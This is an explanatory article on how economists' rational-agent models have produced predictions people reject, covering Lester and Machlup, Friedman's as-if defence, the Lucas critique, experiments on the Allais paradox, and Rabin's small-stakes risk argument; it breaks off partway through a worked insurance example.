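# What economics learned when rational-agent models of people produced predictions people rejected

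## What a rational-agent model is and how people can reject its predictions

A rational-agent model describes people as choosing the available option that best serves their preferences, given what they believe. It assumes those preferences are stable, so economists can use past choices to predict future ones. Economists use such models to work out how shoppers respond to a price or how many people a factory will employ, and to judge whether a policy leaves people better off. Researchers in artificial intelligence have since adopted the same models to infer what people want from what they do. The models have long been useful, but they have also produced predictions, and sometimes advice, that the people they describe would not accept. Economists have argued for most of a century about how much that matters.

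### Lester's manufacturers

One round of the quarrel began in 1946 with the American labour economist Richard Lester. Around 1940, a minimum wage had made Southern labour more expensive relative to Northern labour, yet employment in some of the affected industries then grew more in the South than in the North. Mongin (1997), in *The Marginalist Controversy*, recounts how Lester used a questionnaire to find out what companies did when their relative costs rose.

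Economists already had an answer from marginal analysis, which looks at a decision through its last small step. A firm keeps hiring as long as the next worker adds at least as much to revenue as to costs. If a tenth worker would bring a mill $30 a week, an eleventh $26 and a twelfth $22, the mill hires eleven people at a weekly wage of $25. At $28, the eleventh would cost more than they bring in, so the mill hires ten. The prediction is the same whether the wage rose because of a law or because workers were scarce.

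The manufacturers did not report weighing marginal cost against marginal revenue. When labour costs rose, they most often responded by making production more efficient. Their next most common responses were, in order, introducing labour-saving machinery, selling harder, and changing the price or quality of the product. Cutting output and employment, as the mill in the example does, came last. Lester found even the most common answer awkward, since a firm that can find savings once wages rise must have been passing up profit before. He concluded that the whole marginal approach was in doubt.

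He was not alone. In 1939 two Oxford economists, Hall and Hitch, had questioned 38 firms (not a representative sample) about how they set prices. A large share estimated their average cost at some normal level of output and added a percentage. A firm that prices this way will hit the most profitable price only by accident. Hall and Hitch argued that producers had no choice, because they could not know how demand would respond to a change in price.

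Fritz Machlup replied to all three in the *American Economic Review*, which had published Lester's article. One of his objections was to questionnaires, because he thought the samples were unrepresentative and the answers ambiguous. His distrust had some basis, and *Interview and Other Survey Techniques* illustrates one reason with the example of interviewing accepted and rejected applicants. The interviews may show why one applicant got in and another did not, but they would reveal little about why so few got in overall. That might depend on something none of the applicants had thought about, such as the public's demand for medical services. Similarly, a manager who knows the firm well may be poorly placed to explain the industry.

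Machlup also argued that the surveys had damaged only the simplest textbook model, with perfect competition and a short horizon, and that almost any other marginalist model could accommodate their findings. Milton Friedman, who broadly sided with Machlup, thought this defence came dangerously close to making the theory true by definition.

The best-remembered part of the reply is an example about driving, which Machlup (1967) revisited twenty years later in *Theories of the Firm*. To describe one car overtaking a truck, a theorist has to write down the speeds of three vehicles, the distances between them and the acceleration available. The driver just looks and pulls out, usually safely, without calculating any of this, and nobody thinks this refutes the theorist's equations. Showing that managers cannot compute marginal revenue therefore does not refute marginal analysis.

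Machlup was careful not to claim too much for the analogy. If fog comes down, the theory of overtaking predicts slower traffic and more accidents. It does not predict how fast the traffic will go or whether a particular driver will slow down. It may fail altogether with only a handful of cars on the road, since their drivers might all be confident. On this view, the theory can predict the direction in which the behavior of a large number of people will change when conditions change.

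This fully answers the complaint that managers do not calculate, but it is a much weaker answer to the employment figures Lester started from. A rise in relative wages is a change in conditions, the industries contained many firms, and employment had moved in the opposite direction to the one the model predicted. Mongin makes this objection, and it seems right, though the figures were hardly decisive because the two regions differed in more than their wages, and demand for Southern goods may have been growing faster. In 1967, Machlup called the result a draw. Marginal analysis still dominated the textbooks, but economists had begun to add other managerial goals to the model alongside profit.

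### Friedman's as-if defence

Most economists learned the version of the argument in Friedman's 1953 essay "The Methodology of Positive Economics". According to *Friedman's 1953 essay and the marginalist controversy* (2009), many of the essay's ideas grew out of the dispute over Lester, and the essay did much to settle it.

Friedman held that a theory should be judged by whether it predicts well enough for the purpose at hand. He argued that a useful theory explains a great deal with very little, so its assumptions are always false as descriptions, and that this is no objection to it. His example was expert billiard players. One could predict their shots very well by assuming that they know the mathematics of angles and collisions and do the calculations almost instantly. No one believes they do, but the prediction works because players whose shots fell far short of the mathematical answer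 would not be experts.

Economists likewise model firms as behaving *as if* they knew their costs and demand and set every activity at the level where marginal cost equals marginal revenue, because a firm that strays far from this loses money and eventually closes. What managers believe they are doing doesn't matter to the model. Friedman compared asking managers how they decide to asking eighty-year-olds for the secret of their long lives.

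Friedman's essay is more cautious than its reputation suggests. One of its examples is the formula for a falling body, which ignores air resistance. The formula works for a ball dropped from a roof but fails badly for a feather, or for a ball dropped from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet. Friedman counted the statement of where a formula works as part of the theory, and expected people to have to revise that statement as they learned more. He also wrote that a theory that successfully predicts how a market behaves will not necessarily succeed when put to another use.

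The defence mainly protects prediction in familiar conditions, where it can be strong. For example, managers said they set prices by a full-cost rule, but the economist Heflebower reviewed the evidence for a 1953 conference and found that the percentage firms added to their costs varied over time, roughly in step with demand. He also found that actual selling prices drifted away from the full-cost figure over the business cycle. The firms departed from their stated rule in about the direction that profit would require.

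About the direction, at any rate. The theory of monopoly gives an exact formula for the margin:

(P − MC) / P = 1 / e

P is the price, MC the marginal cost, and e the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by one per cent. If e is 4, the margin should be a quarter of the price, so a good with a marginal cost of $3 should sell for $4. Mongin complains that Heflebower never tried even a rough test of this and settled for observing that demand mattered somehow. This was a weak test for a school of thought that wanted its theories judged by their predictions. Friedman noticed a similar lapse in the replies to Lester, who had cited evidence on employment after minimum-wage changes. Only one other paper in the exchange, a short comment by George Stigler, discussed that evidence.

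Economists have run many such tests since. David Card and Alan Krueger found employment effects close to zero and dedicated their 1995 book on the minimum wage to Lester. But they proposed a model that still uses marginal analysis, in which employers have some power to set wages, rather than adopting Lester's explanation. In *Minimum Wage Channels of Adjustment*, Hirsch, Kaufman and Zelenska (2013) studied payroll records from restaurants in Georgia and Alabama after the federal increases of 2007 to 2009. They found that the effects on jobs and hours varied and were mostly too small to distinguish from chance. The restaurants adjusted through prices, profits, staff turnover and stricter standards of work, much like the responses Lester's manufacturers had described. The argument continues. In the Cato Institute's *Was Friedman Wrong about Minimum Wage*, an author who shares Friedman's dislike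 of minimum wages still judges the 1953 essay far too hopeful that evidence would shrink such disagreements.

The defence leaves two questions open, one of which is what happens in new conditions. If the billiard table were tilted by two degrees, a player who really was solving equations would put in the new slope and carry on, while a player with a trained eye would miss for a while, even though the two were indistinguishable before the tilt. Bankruptcy may remove firms badly adapted to the conditions they have lived through, but it cannot adapt them to conditions that have not yet occurred, and nothing comparable removes households that budget badly.

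The other is welfare, meaning how well off people are by their own judgement. Suppose an employee never joins the company pension scheme. A model in which the employee dislikes saving predicts this behaviour perfectly, but so does one in which the employee wants to save and has never got round to filling in the form. If the company starts enrolling people automatically, it slightly harms the first employee and considerably helps the second. Predictive success under the old arrangement cannot show which description fits the employee, so the truth of the assumption matters a good deal here. Economists also contested Friedman's dismissal of assumptions on more general grounds, among them Melitz (1965) in *Friedman and Machlup on the Significance of Testing Economic Assumptions*.

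### The parts of the model

Lester's firms wanted profit, which is measured in dollars. People want many different things, so to model them in the same way economists use *utility*, a number assigned to each option, with higher numbers for more preferred options. *Utility maximisation* is choosing the option with the highest number. The numbers need only rank the options and don't have to measure pleasure, as the word "utility" might suggest. A person's preferences must be reasonably orderly to be ranked this way. Somebody who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea has no utility function.

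When outcomes are uncertain, the standard rule is *expected utility*. Multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, and add up the results:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the outcomes, p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities, and u is the person's utility function. Suppose a person starts with nothing and their utility is the square root of the money they end up with. A coin toss that pays $100 or nothing has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. A certain $25 also has a utility of 5, so this person would swap the toss for any certain amount above $25, even though the toss pays $50 on average. Economists call this risk aversion. In the formula, it comes entirely from the bend in the square-root curve, which means that the second $50 adds less utility than the first. The formula follows from a few consistency rules. One of them, the independence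 axiom, says that a preference between two gambles should not change when the same third gamble is mixed into both.

Choices over time need one more ingredient. *Exponential discounting* shrinks the value of a future benefit by the same proportion for every period of waiting:

U = u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …

where u₀ is the utility a person gets now, u₁ the utility a period from now, and δ (delta) a number between 0 and 1. Let δ be 0.9 a year and, to keep things simple, let a dollar count as one unit of utility. Then $110 in a year's time is worth 99 today, and the person would rather have $100 now. Ask the same person to choose between $100 in ten years and $110 in eleven. Both values shrink by the same further factor, 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, so the $100 still wins. It goes on winning as the date approaches. An exponential discounter who makes a plan will therefore stick to it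 unless some news arrives, which anyone who has planned to start a diet on Monday may find surprising.

Most of what economists study involves many people at once. In an *equilibrium*, everyone's choice is the best they can make given what everyone else is doing, so nobody has a reason to change. If two roads into a town take 20 and 30 minutes, drivers will switch from the slower road to the faster one until the times are equal. In *Economics and Knowledge*, Hayek also applied the idea to a single person, asking which of the person's actions fit with one another.

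To use a rational-agent model, economists need a way to find out what people prefer. In 1938, Paul Samuelson introduced *revealed preference*, the practice of inferring what people want from what they choose. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another was affordable, the economist infers that the shopper prefers the first. Later purchases can test this inference. If the same shopper later buys the second basket when the first is still affordable, no stable ranking fits the purchases. The inference also needs an assumption about beliefs, because a diner who orders fish without knowing it has gone off has not revealed a preference for bad fish.

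### Why economists want structural models

Looking at past behavior is simpler than using a rational-agent model, and for many purposes it is better. For example, to learn how people respond to a tax, one could look at what they did the last time it went up. But this method doesn't work for a policy that nobody has tried, because there is no past data on it.

Suppose a government is thinking of paying poor families $20 a month for each child who stays in school, where no such payment has ever existed. Take a family with an income of $200 a month and a child who could earn $50 by working. With the payment, the family would have $220 if the child studies and $250 if the child works. A second family, with no payment, an income of $220 and a child who could earn $30, has the same two options. Families like the second are already in the data. If parents care only about money and schooling, an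 economist can use what those families do now to predict how the first family will respond to the payment.

That is a small *structural model*. It uses data to estimate preferences and constraints (here, how much income parents will give up for schooling) and then predicts behaviour under conditions not yet seen. Models used in practice usually allow for some randomness in choice, often through the logit choice rule, which makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to the exponential of its utility.

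The prediction depends on the assumption that parents care only about money and schooling, so that a dollar from the government counts for exactly as much as a dollar from wages. If some parents resent the payment, or conclude from it that the school must be bad, the two families no longer face the same choice and the prediction will be wrong. The economist cannot learn this from school attendance before the scheme, because parents had not yet been offered the payment.

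In 1976 Robert Lucas gave the best-known argument for taking this trouble. Governments at the time relied on large statistical models built from correlations in past data. One correlation linked higher inflation to lower unemployment, which seemed to mean that a country could have more jobs if it accepted some inflation. Lucas pointed out that the correlation depended on what people expected. Workers and firms who mistake a general rise in prices for a rise in demand for their own work will produce more. If a government creates inflation on purpose, year after year, people come to expect it and stop making the mistake, so the extra jobs disappear but the inflation remains.

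Old correlations may break when policy changes, because people adjust their behaviour to the policy. Economists call this the *Lucas critique*. The usual remedy is to estimate things that a policy change should not affect, such as tastes and technology, and to work out the new behaviour from those.

It is a good remedy if the estimates capture people's tastes. Friedman had observed in the 1953 essay that if one hypothesis fits the available evidence, infinitely many others do too. If a firm's costs and sales have been steady for years, a model in which it maximises profit and a model in which it adds 25 per cent to average cost may fit its past prices equally well. In a slump, a profit-maximising firm would probably cut its price. A firm that adds 25 per cent would raise its price if it recalculated its average cost, because its overheads would be spread over fewer sales.

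The as-if defence is most convincing when conditions stay the same, but then a simple correlation would often be enough. Economists build structural models for cases where conditions change, and in those cases it matters in practice whether people are maximising or only look as though they are.

### Three ways to reject a model

Lester's critics complained that the survey did not separate what firms did from what managers thought about it. Their complaint had merit, and it helps to distinguish three kinds of rejection.

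Rejection *in behaviour* means that people act differently from what the model predicts, as when Southern industries added jobs faster than Northern ones after Southern labour became more expensive. People can do this without having any opinion about the model. An economist finds the mismatch by comparing the prediction with the data, and often another economist then changes the model to remove it.

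In rejection *on reflection*, the people who made the choice judge the model themselves. They compare its prediction with what they chose and decline to follow it. For example, someone about to drive through a snowstorm to use a theatre ticket hears that the money is gone either way, agrees, and still drives to the theatre. Such rejection counts most against a model that economists offer as advice on how to choose well. The evidence is delicate, though, because it depends heavily on how clearly someone explained the principle and how hard they pressed people to accept it.

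Rejection *of the account or policy* covers people who deny the model's description of them, or who object to a policy or valuation based on it. A manager who says that the firm sets prices by adding a margin to average cost, without considering marginal revenue, is denying the description. Friedman would give this denial no weight, and for forecasting prices that may be fair. Such denials are harder to dismiss when officials use the model to justify a policy as what people want, because those people are then disputing the justification itself.

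These kinds of rejection need not occur together, since people can behave as a model predicts and still reject its account of why. Managers who said they set prices by adding a margin to average cost were rejecting the theory's account, yet in the evidence Heflebower reviewed, those margins moved roughly in step with demand, much as the theory predicts. An employee who never joins the pension scheme does exactly what the model of a person who dislikes saving predicts, but might still be dismayed to hear that an economist had called this a preference.

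## People who break a rule of rational choice and are then shown the rule

By the early 1950s some economists were using expected utility to predict how people would gamble, and many recommended it as the sensible way to gamble. That advice can still be sound if people don't follow it, but it is much harder to defend if they still reject it after thinking it over. The French economist Maurice Allais designed an example in which he thought a sensible person could reject expected utility on reflection, and experimenters still disagree about whether people do.

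### Allais's gambles

Allais published the example in 1953, with prizes in millions of francs. The American statistician Leonard Savage, whose own theory it challenged, restated it in dollars. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) reprint his version in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*. A person makes two choices, one between Gambles 1 and 2 and another between Gambles 3 and 4.

| | Chance of $2,500,000 | Chance of $500,000 | Chance of nothing |
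|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Gamble 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Gamble 3 | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| Gamble 4 | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Many people pick Gamble 1 and then Gamble 4. Half a million dollars is a fortune, and a chance at two million more does not seem worth even a 1 per cent risk of getting nothing. In the second choice, they will probably get nothing whichever gamble they pick. An 11 per cent chance of winning feels much like a 10 per cent chance, so they pick the gamble with the bigger prize.

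Expected utility permits either choice taken alone, but not the two together. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 means that

u(500,000) > 0.10 u(2,500,000) + 0.89 u(500,000) + 0.01 u(0)

Taking 0.89 u(500,000) from both sides leaves

0.11 u(500,000) > 0.10 u(2,500,000) + 0.01 u(0)

Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 means that

0.10 u(2,500,000) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(500,000) + 0.89 u(0)

and taking 0.89 u(0) from both sides leaves

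0.10 u(2,500,000) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(500,000)

That is the earlier inequality turned round. No utility function satisfies both, however sharply its curve bends, so risk aversion cannot explain the choices.

Economists usually blame the independence axiom. Imagine a side bet with ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000 and one chance in eleven of nothing. Gamble 1 pays $500,000 for certain, which can be split into an 11 per cent chance of $500,000 and an 89 per cent chance of $500,000. Gamble 2 replaces the $500,000 in the 11 per cent part with the side bet. Gambles 3 and 4 are the same as Gambles 1 and 2, except that the 89 per cent part pays nothing. According to the axiom, the payoff in the 89 per cent part should make no difference, so anyone who prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 should also prefer Gamble 3 to Gamble 4. Mongin (2019) points out in *The Allais paradox* that the derivation also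 assumes people treat a gamble whose prize is another gamble as the same thing as a single gamble with the same overall odds. Someone could reject that assumption and still accept the axiom.

Textbooks tend to present Allais's example as evidence about how people behave. Mongin went back to the proceedings of a conference on risk held in Paris in May 1952 and found that hardly anyone there wanted to defend expected utility as a description of behaviour. Paul Samuelson, one of its champions, had given it up as an account of real behaviour and argued for it as a standard of rationality. Allais was challenging that standard. He argued that a very prudent person may reasonably accept a lower expected gain for certainty when it is available and take more risk when it is not. He also thought it wrong to value the chances in a gamble one at a time. The value of eleven chances in a hundred of winning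 a fortune may depend on whether the other eighty-nine pay the same fortune or nothing.

### Savage changes a choice

Savage had come to the conference to present his axioms for expected utility. During a lunch break Allais put the choices to him, and Savage took Gambles 1 and 4, which contradicted those axioms. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he described the episode and explained that he changed his mind after picturing the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets.

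| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

If one of tickets 12 to 100 is drawn, the two gambles in each choice pay the same amount. Savage therefore considered only tickets 1 to 11, where both choices are between a sure $500,000 and ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. He preferred the sure money, so he kept his choice of Gamble 1 and switched to Gamble 3. He wrote that in switching he had "corrected an error".

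Savage admitted that he still found his first answers attractive. To explain how a preference could be an error, he described a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who considers adding a radio, which would bring the bill to $2,228.41. The difference seems small to the man until he realizes that if he already owned the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio for it.

Savage's comparison helps less than it seems to, because he never explains why one way of looking at the money, or at the odds, is the correct one. As Dietrich and colleagues observe, $93.85 feels small beside two thousand dollars but substantial by itself, much as the gap between 89 and 90 per cent feels smaller than the gap between zero and 1 per cent. A defender of Allais could reply that the ticket table begs the question, because it leads the reader to set aside tickets 12 to 100, the tickets that make Gamble 1 a certainty.

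Savage was also a very atypical subject, because he had invented the theory. Experiments can test whether his argument persuades other people.

### Arguing with other people

Allais sent out a questionnaire in 1952, and 46 per cent of the answers to his example violated expected utility, though he did not publish the figure until 1979. Mongin lists five experiments from 1968 to 1979, with violation rates between 27 and 61 per cent. The highest rate came from the paper in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced prospect theory, their rival theory of choice under risk.

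These rates show only that people broke the rule, not whether they would still reject it on reflection. Tversky and Paul Slovic had tested that in 1974. They gave 29 people Allais's choices, showed each an argument for the opposite answer and asked them to choose again. Breaking the rule was still the most common pattern afterwards, but the sample was small and no money was at stake.

In 2024, experimenters at the University of Osnabrück published a larger version with 147 subjects, whom they paid according to their choices. Subjects who had broken the rule read Savage's case for following it, while those who had followed it read Allais's case for taking the safe gamble in the first choice and the risky one in the second. At first 60 people (41 per cent) broke the rule, split about evenly between Allais's pattern and its opposite. After reading the arguments, 61 broke it, 50 of them in Allais's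 pattern.

Savage's argument persuaded 32 of the 60 people who read it, or 53 per cent, to accept the rule. The total number of violations barely changed because 33 of the 87 people who read Allais's argument abandoned the rule. The two shifts nearly cancelled out because of how many people started on each side. If 60 per cent had broken the rule at first, and the two arguments had persuaded the same shares of their readers, violations would have fallen to about 43 per cent.

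The change of pattern is more informative. Most people who had made the reverse violation, taking Gamble 2 and then Gamble 3, gave it up once they saw the rule, as one would expect if they had made a mistake, while Allais's pattern gained supporters once people saw a reason for it. The design helped to produce this change, because participants read no argument for the reverse violation, though it is hard to think of one.

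### Letting people pick the rule first

An experimenter's argument carries some authority, and people may go along with it out of politeness. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) instead confronted people with their own earlier statements. Their main experiment covered six axioms and had 110 subjects, mostly students at Ohio State University.

Nielsen and Rehbeck first showed subjects each axiom as a pattern of coloured circles, which stood for gambles the subjects had not yet seen. Subjects could let the rule choose for them or make the choice themselves. Under transitivity, for example, someone who picked A over B and B over C would automatically get A in a choice between A and C. They also offered the opposite of each axiom as a control, such as a rule that would give the same person C. Anyone who just liked rules, or wanted to please the experimenter, should have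 accepted the controls too. Subjects accepted the real axioms about 85 per cent of the time and the controls about 10 per cent.

Subjects then made 33 choices between gambles, using questions from earlier studies that had often led people to break the axioms. Subjects who had asked to follow an axiom were no better at obeying it. They broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had not asked, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

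Finally, each subject saw the rule they had asked for next to the choices that broke it, and could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. Across all six axioms, they changed their choices in 47 per cent of cases and dropped the rule in 13 per cent. On these figures Savage's reaction looks fairly common, though less so for independence, the axiom he was defending. Of all subjects, 83 per cent chose independence as a rule, and three-quarters of those broke it at least once. The table shows how they responded, and the results of an online experiment in which Nielsen and Rehbeck put the same axiom to 500 people. The small remainder in each row made some other change.

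| | Violations | Left the conflict | Dropped the rule | Changed the gambles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms, laboratory | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% |
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Opposite of independence, laboratory | 29 | 38% | 28% | 24% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% |

The online rows are a problem for Savage's view, because people changed their gambles to fit independence 31 per cent of the time and did the same for a rule that no one has ever defended. The comparison is imperfect, since people who adopt an absurd rule are probably not paying much attention, and subjects who understood the instructions less well were more likely to adopt it. Even so, the 31 per cent is hard to treat as a measure of commitment to independence.

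The online subjects also took a test made of questions with a tempting wrong answer. Among people with below-average scores, 36 per cent made Savage's correction by changing their gambles, and 17 per cent dropped the axiom. Among those with above-average scores, 27 per cent changed their gambles and 30 per cent dropped the axiom. This is only a correlation, but it is some evidence against the view that clear thinking leads people to make Savage's correction.

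### Why the experiments disagree

Two papers from early 2026 go back over this result. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one axiom at a time, asking whether people changed their gambles more readily to fit the real axiom than to fit its opposite. They found a clear difference for only two of the six. One was transitivity. The other was the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which here means that a gamble someone picks out of three should still be their pick when one of the other two disappears. (Economists use the same name for a related rule about choice probabilities.)

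Bayle and colleagues then ran a new experiment on IIA alone, with 451 people. On average, subjects who had asked for the rule and then broken it removed 21 per cent of their violations, compared with 7 per cent for the opposite rule. The difference was much smaller than in the original laboratory data, where the figures were 71 and 17 per cent. For other axioms, the lack of a clear difference is not always strong evidence that none exists. For the consistency axiom, subjects changed their gambles in 79 per cent of violations, but there were only seven violations of its opposite to compare them with.

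Bayle and colleagues offer two explanations for violations of independence. People may reject the axiom, or they may fail to see that they have broken it because the arithmetic of mixing one gamble into another is hard to follow. These explanations have opposite implications for Savage, and a third axiom in the data helps to choose between them. First-order stochastic dominance tells people to take a gamble if, for every sum of money, it gives a better chance of winning more than that sum. It was the most popular of the six axioms, and 90 per cent of people asked for it. Yet 85 per cent of those people broke it, and they left 49 per cent of the violations unchanged. It is hard to believe that in half of these cases people had thought it over and wanted the worse gamble. Many of the unrepaired violations of independence may also be due to confusion or fatigue. The Osnabrück subjects who kept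 breaking the rule are more likely to have rejected it, since they had read an explanation in terms of the actual gambles.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, rebuilt the experiment at the University of Bonn and came to nearly the opposite conclusion from Nielsen and Rehbeck. They called a violation a mistake if the subject ended up wanting the axiom and obeying it, and intentional if the subject ended up declining the axiom and still breaking it. About 70 per cent of the violations that fitted either description were intentional. They tested branch independence rather than the general form of independence. Branch independence says that if two gambles share an outcome with the same probability, replacing it with another shared outcome, as happens with tickets 12 to 100 in Savage's table, should not change the preference between them.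 For this axiom, the intentional share was 91 per cent.

Herweg and colleagues left out the control axioms that the Ohio experiment included. Only 40 per cent of their subjects asked for branch independence, compared with 82 per cent in Ohio. The missing control axioms could explain the gap, since a sensible rule may look better among silly ones. But Herweg and colleagues also changed the pictures and renamed the rules "choice assistants", and they did not test the effect of the control axioms separately.

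The results depend a good deal on who gets to revise. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had asked for an axiom and then broken it, which excludes anyone who disliked the axiom from the start. Herweg and colleagues let all their subjects revisit everything. When they reanalysed only the people who had first asked for the axiom, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for every axiom, including from 91 to 63 per cent for branch independence and from 73 to 43 per cent for transitivity.

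The way the gambles were displayed affected whether people broke dominance, but barely changed the share of intentional violations. The Bonn experimenters used layouts that let subjects see what each gamble would have paid for any number the computer might draw. This could give a person who dislikes regret a reason to break a rule. A separate group of 112 saw the plain lists of prizes and odds that Nielsen and Rehbeck had used. Nobody in that group broke dominance, while 52 per cent of subjects who saw the fuller layouts did so at least once.

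The 70 per cent figure also depends on a broad definition of intentional violation. Someone who declined an axiom because they did not follow the explanation, and later clicked through the revision screen without changing anything, would count as violating it intentionally. Someone who wanted to follow the axiom but kept the gambles that broke it would fall into a residual category, although such people account for almost half of the independence violations in the Ohio laboratory. In the Bonn data, only a quarter of the cases are clear mistakes or clearly intentional violations, and most of the rest involve no violation.

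### How sturdy the pattern is

All of this assumes there is a regular pattern to explain. In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) reviewed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the paradox fragile. It tends to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical and the middle prize is close to the top one. With some other arrangements of the odds, it tends to reverse. The even split in Osnabrück before anyone had read an argument fits this account.

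McGranaghan and colleagues (2024) raised a further doubt, about a related example that Allais devised at the same time. A person chooses between a safe gamble and a riskier one with a larger prize, then chooses again after both chances of winning are reduced by the same factor. Expected utility requires the same choice each time, but people often move to the riskier gamble. Randomness in people's choices can produce this pattern even when their preferences satisfy expected utility. Suppose everyone prefers the safe gamble by 2 units of utility and chooses by the logit rule, so that they take it 88 per cent of the time. If both chances shrink to a quarter of their original size, the gap shrinks to half a unit, and they take the safe gamble only 62 per cent of the time. About 33 per cent of people would then move from safe to risky and 7 per cent from risky to safe, which looks like a systematic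 violation. McGranaghan and colleagues avoided this problem by having 900 people put values on the gambles instead of choosing between them, and found no systematic preference of the kind the example suggests.

In Allais's original pair, the gap in expected utility is the same in both choices, as the algebra above shows, so simple randomness would produce equal numbers of violations in each direction. Randomness could explain the even split at the start of the Osnabrück experiment, but not why 50 of the 61 violations followed Allais's pattern after people had read the arguments.

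### What a mistake could be

A person who adds 11,866 to 14,977 and gets 26,853 has broken a rule they accept, and checking the sum gives them the right answer, 26,843. Dietrich and colleagues take this example from the philosopher John Broome. Savage's case was harder to correct. Someone who chose Gambles 1 and 4 and accepts independence knows that one of the choices has to change, but can't tell from the axiom which one, because Gambles 1 and 3 would satisfy it and so would Gambles 2 and 4. Savage kept Gamble 1 and switched to Gamble 3 because he preferred a sure $500,000. Another person could study the same table of tickets, prefer ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000, and switch from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 instead.

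The decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa has proposed that a person's behaviour is rational if they do not want to change it after seeing it analysed. By that test, the same choices were irrational for Savage, who changed his, and rational for the Osnabrück subjects who stood by theirs. The test is hard to apply to someone who accepts the axiom but keeps the choices that break it. That person may be tired or confused, or may see the axiom as a good general rule and this case as an exception, as people do with most of the rules they live by.

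Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that if a person wants to follow the independence axiom, an adviser might make them better off by giving them an option that fits it, even if they would not have chosen that option. With Allais's gambles, the adviser would first have to decide which of the person's two choices to overrule. Economists disagree about whether there is always an underlying "true" preference that could settle which one.

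## Small bets that imply absurd choices about large ones

In 2000 the American economist Matthew Rabin challenged expected utility with one small bet, where Allais had used two matched choices. A coin toss decides whether a person loses $100 or wins $110, and many people would rather not play. Economists had long attributed such refusals to risk aversion, which the theory represents as a bend in the utility curve. Rabin proved that if the curve bends enough to explain the refusal at every level of wealth, the same person must also turn down bets that almost anyone would take.

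Suppose someone owns $200,000 and their utility is the square root of their wealth. Over a few hundred dollars their utility curve is almost straight, so they would risk $100 on a coin toss for any prize above about $100.03. For them to refuse the same bet with a $110 prize, the curve would have to bend far more sharply. If they would refuse it however rich they were, the curve would have to bend that sharply at every level of wealth.

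### From $110 to any prize at all

Cox and Sadiraj, in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*, set out a version of the proof that needs only school algebra. Write w for the person's wealth and u for their utility, and assume that each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before. Marginal utility, written u′(w), is what one more dollar adds at wealth w. A person who refuses the bet gains no more utility from winning $110 than they lose from losing $100:

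u(w + 110) − u(w) ≤ u(w) − u(w − 100)

Of the $110 won, the last dollar adds the least, so the left side is at least 110 × u′(w + 110). Of the $100 lost, the last dollar to go hurts the most, so the right side is at most 100 × u′(w − 100). Putting these together gives

110 × u′(w + 110) ≤ 100 × u′(w − 100)

The two wealth levels in this line are $210 apart, so marginal utility falls by at least one-eleventh when the person becomes $210 richer. Because they refuse the bet at every level of wealth, marginal utility falls by at least one-eleventh again with each further $210.

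Now choose the units so that one more dollar at the person's current wealth adds 1. The first $210 of a prize adds at most 210 units, the next $210 at most ten-elevenths of that, and the series has a finite sum:

210 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 210 × 11 = 2,310

By contrast, the first $210 lost lowers utility by at least 210 units, and each further $210 lowers it by at least 1.1 times as much as the one before, so the total drop in utility has no limit.

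| Amount won or lost | Most that winning it can add | Least that losing it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| $210 | 210 | 210 |
| $420 | 401 | 441 |
| $840 | 732 | 975 |
| $1,680 | 1,232 | 2,402 |
| Any larger prize | under 2,310 | |

Losing $1,680 lowers the person's utility by at least 2,402 units, and no prize can raise it by more than 2,310. The person must therefore refuse a coin toss that risks $1,680, even if the prize for winning is a billion dollars.

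Rabin's own argument is tighter and needs a loss of only $1,000. The person doesn't have to refuse the small bet at every level of wealth either. *Small Stakes Risk Aversion in the Laboratory* (Harrison, Lau and colleagues, 2017) repeats one of Rabin's examples, in which a person refuses the small bet at any wealth between $100 and $300,000. At $290,000, that person must turn down a coin toss that risks $2,000 for a gain of $12 million.

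Nobody has offered people that bet in an experiment. Instead, readers notice that they would refuse the small bet, follow the proof, and decide whether they can accept its conclusion. Those who reject it do so on reflection, and it is hard to imagine many of them being talked out of it, the way Savage was over Allais's gambles.

### Paying too much for a low deductible

People also avoid small risks when they spend their own money. Sydnor (2010), in *(Over)insuring Modest Risks*, studied how customers of a home insurer chose their deductible, the part of a claim that the customer pays. Most chose a low deductible, and the extra premium they paid for it was well above what the extra cover would pay out on average. Sydnor fitted a standard model to these choices and got implausibly high levels of risk aversion.

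A worked example shows how high. Suppose that cutting the deductible from $1,000 to $500 adds $100 to the yearly premium, and that the household has a 5 per cent chance of making a claim. It pays $100 for cover worth $25 on average. Economists often measure risk aversion by the number γ (gamma) in the utility function

u(w) = w^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

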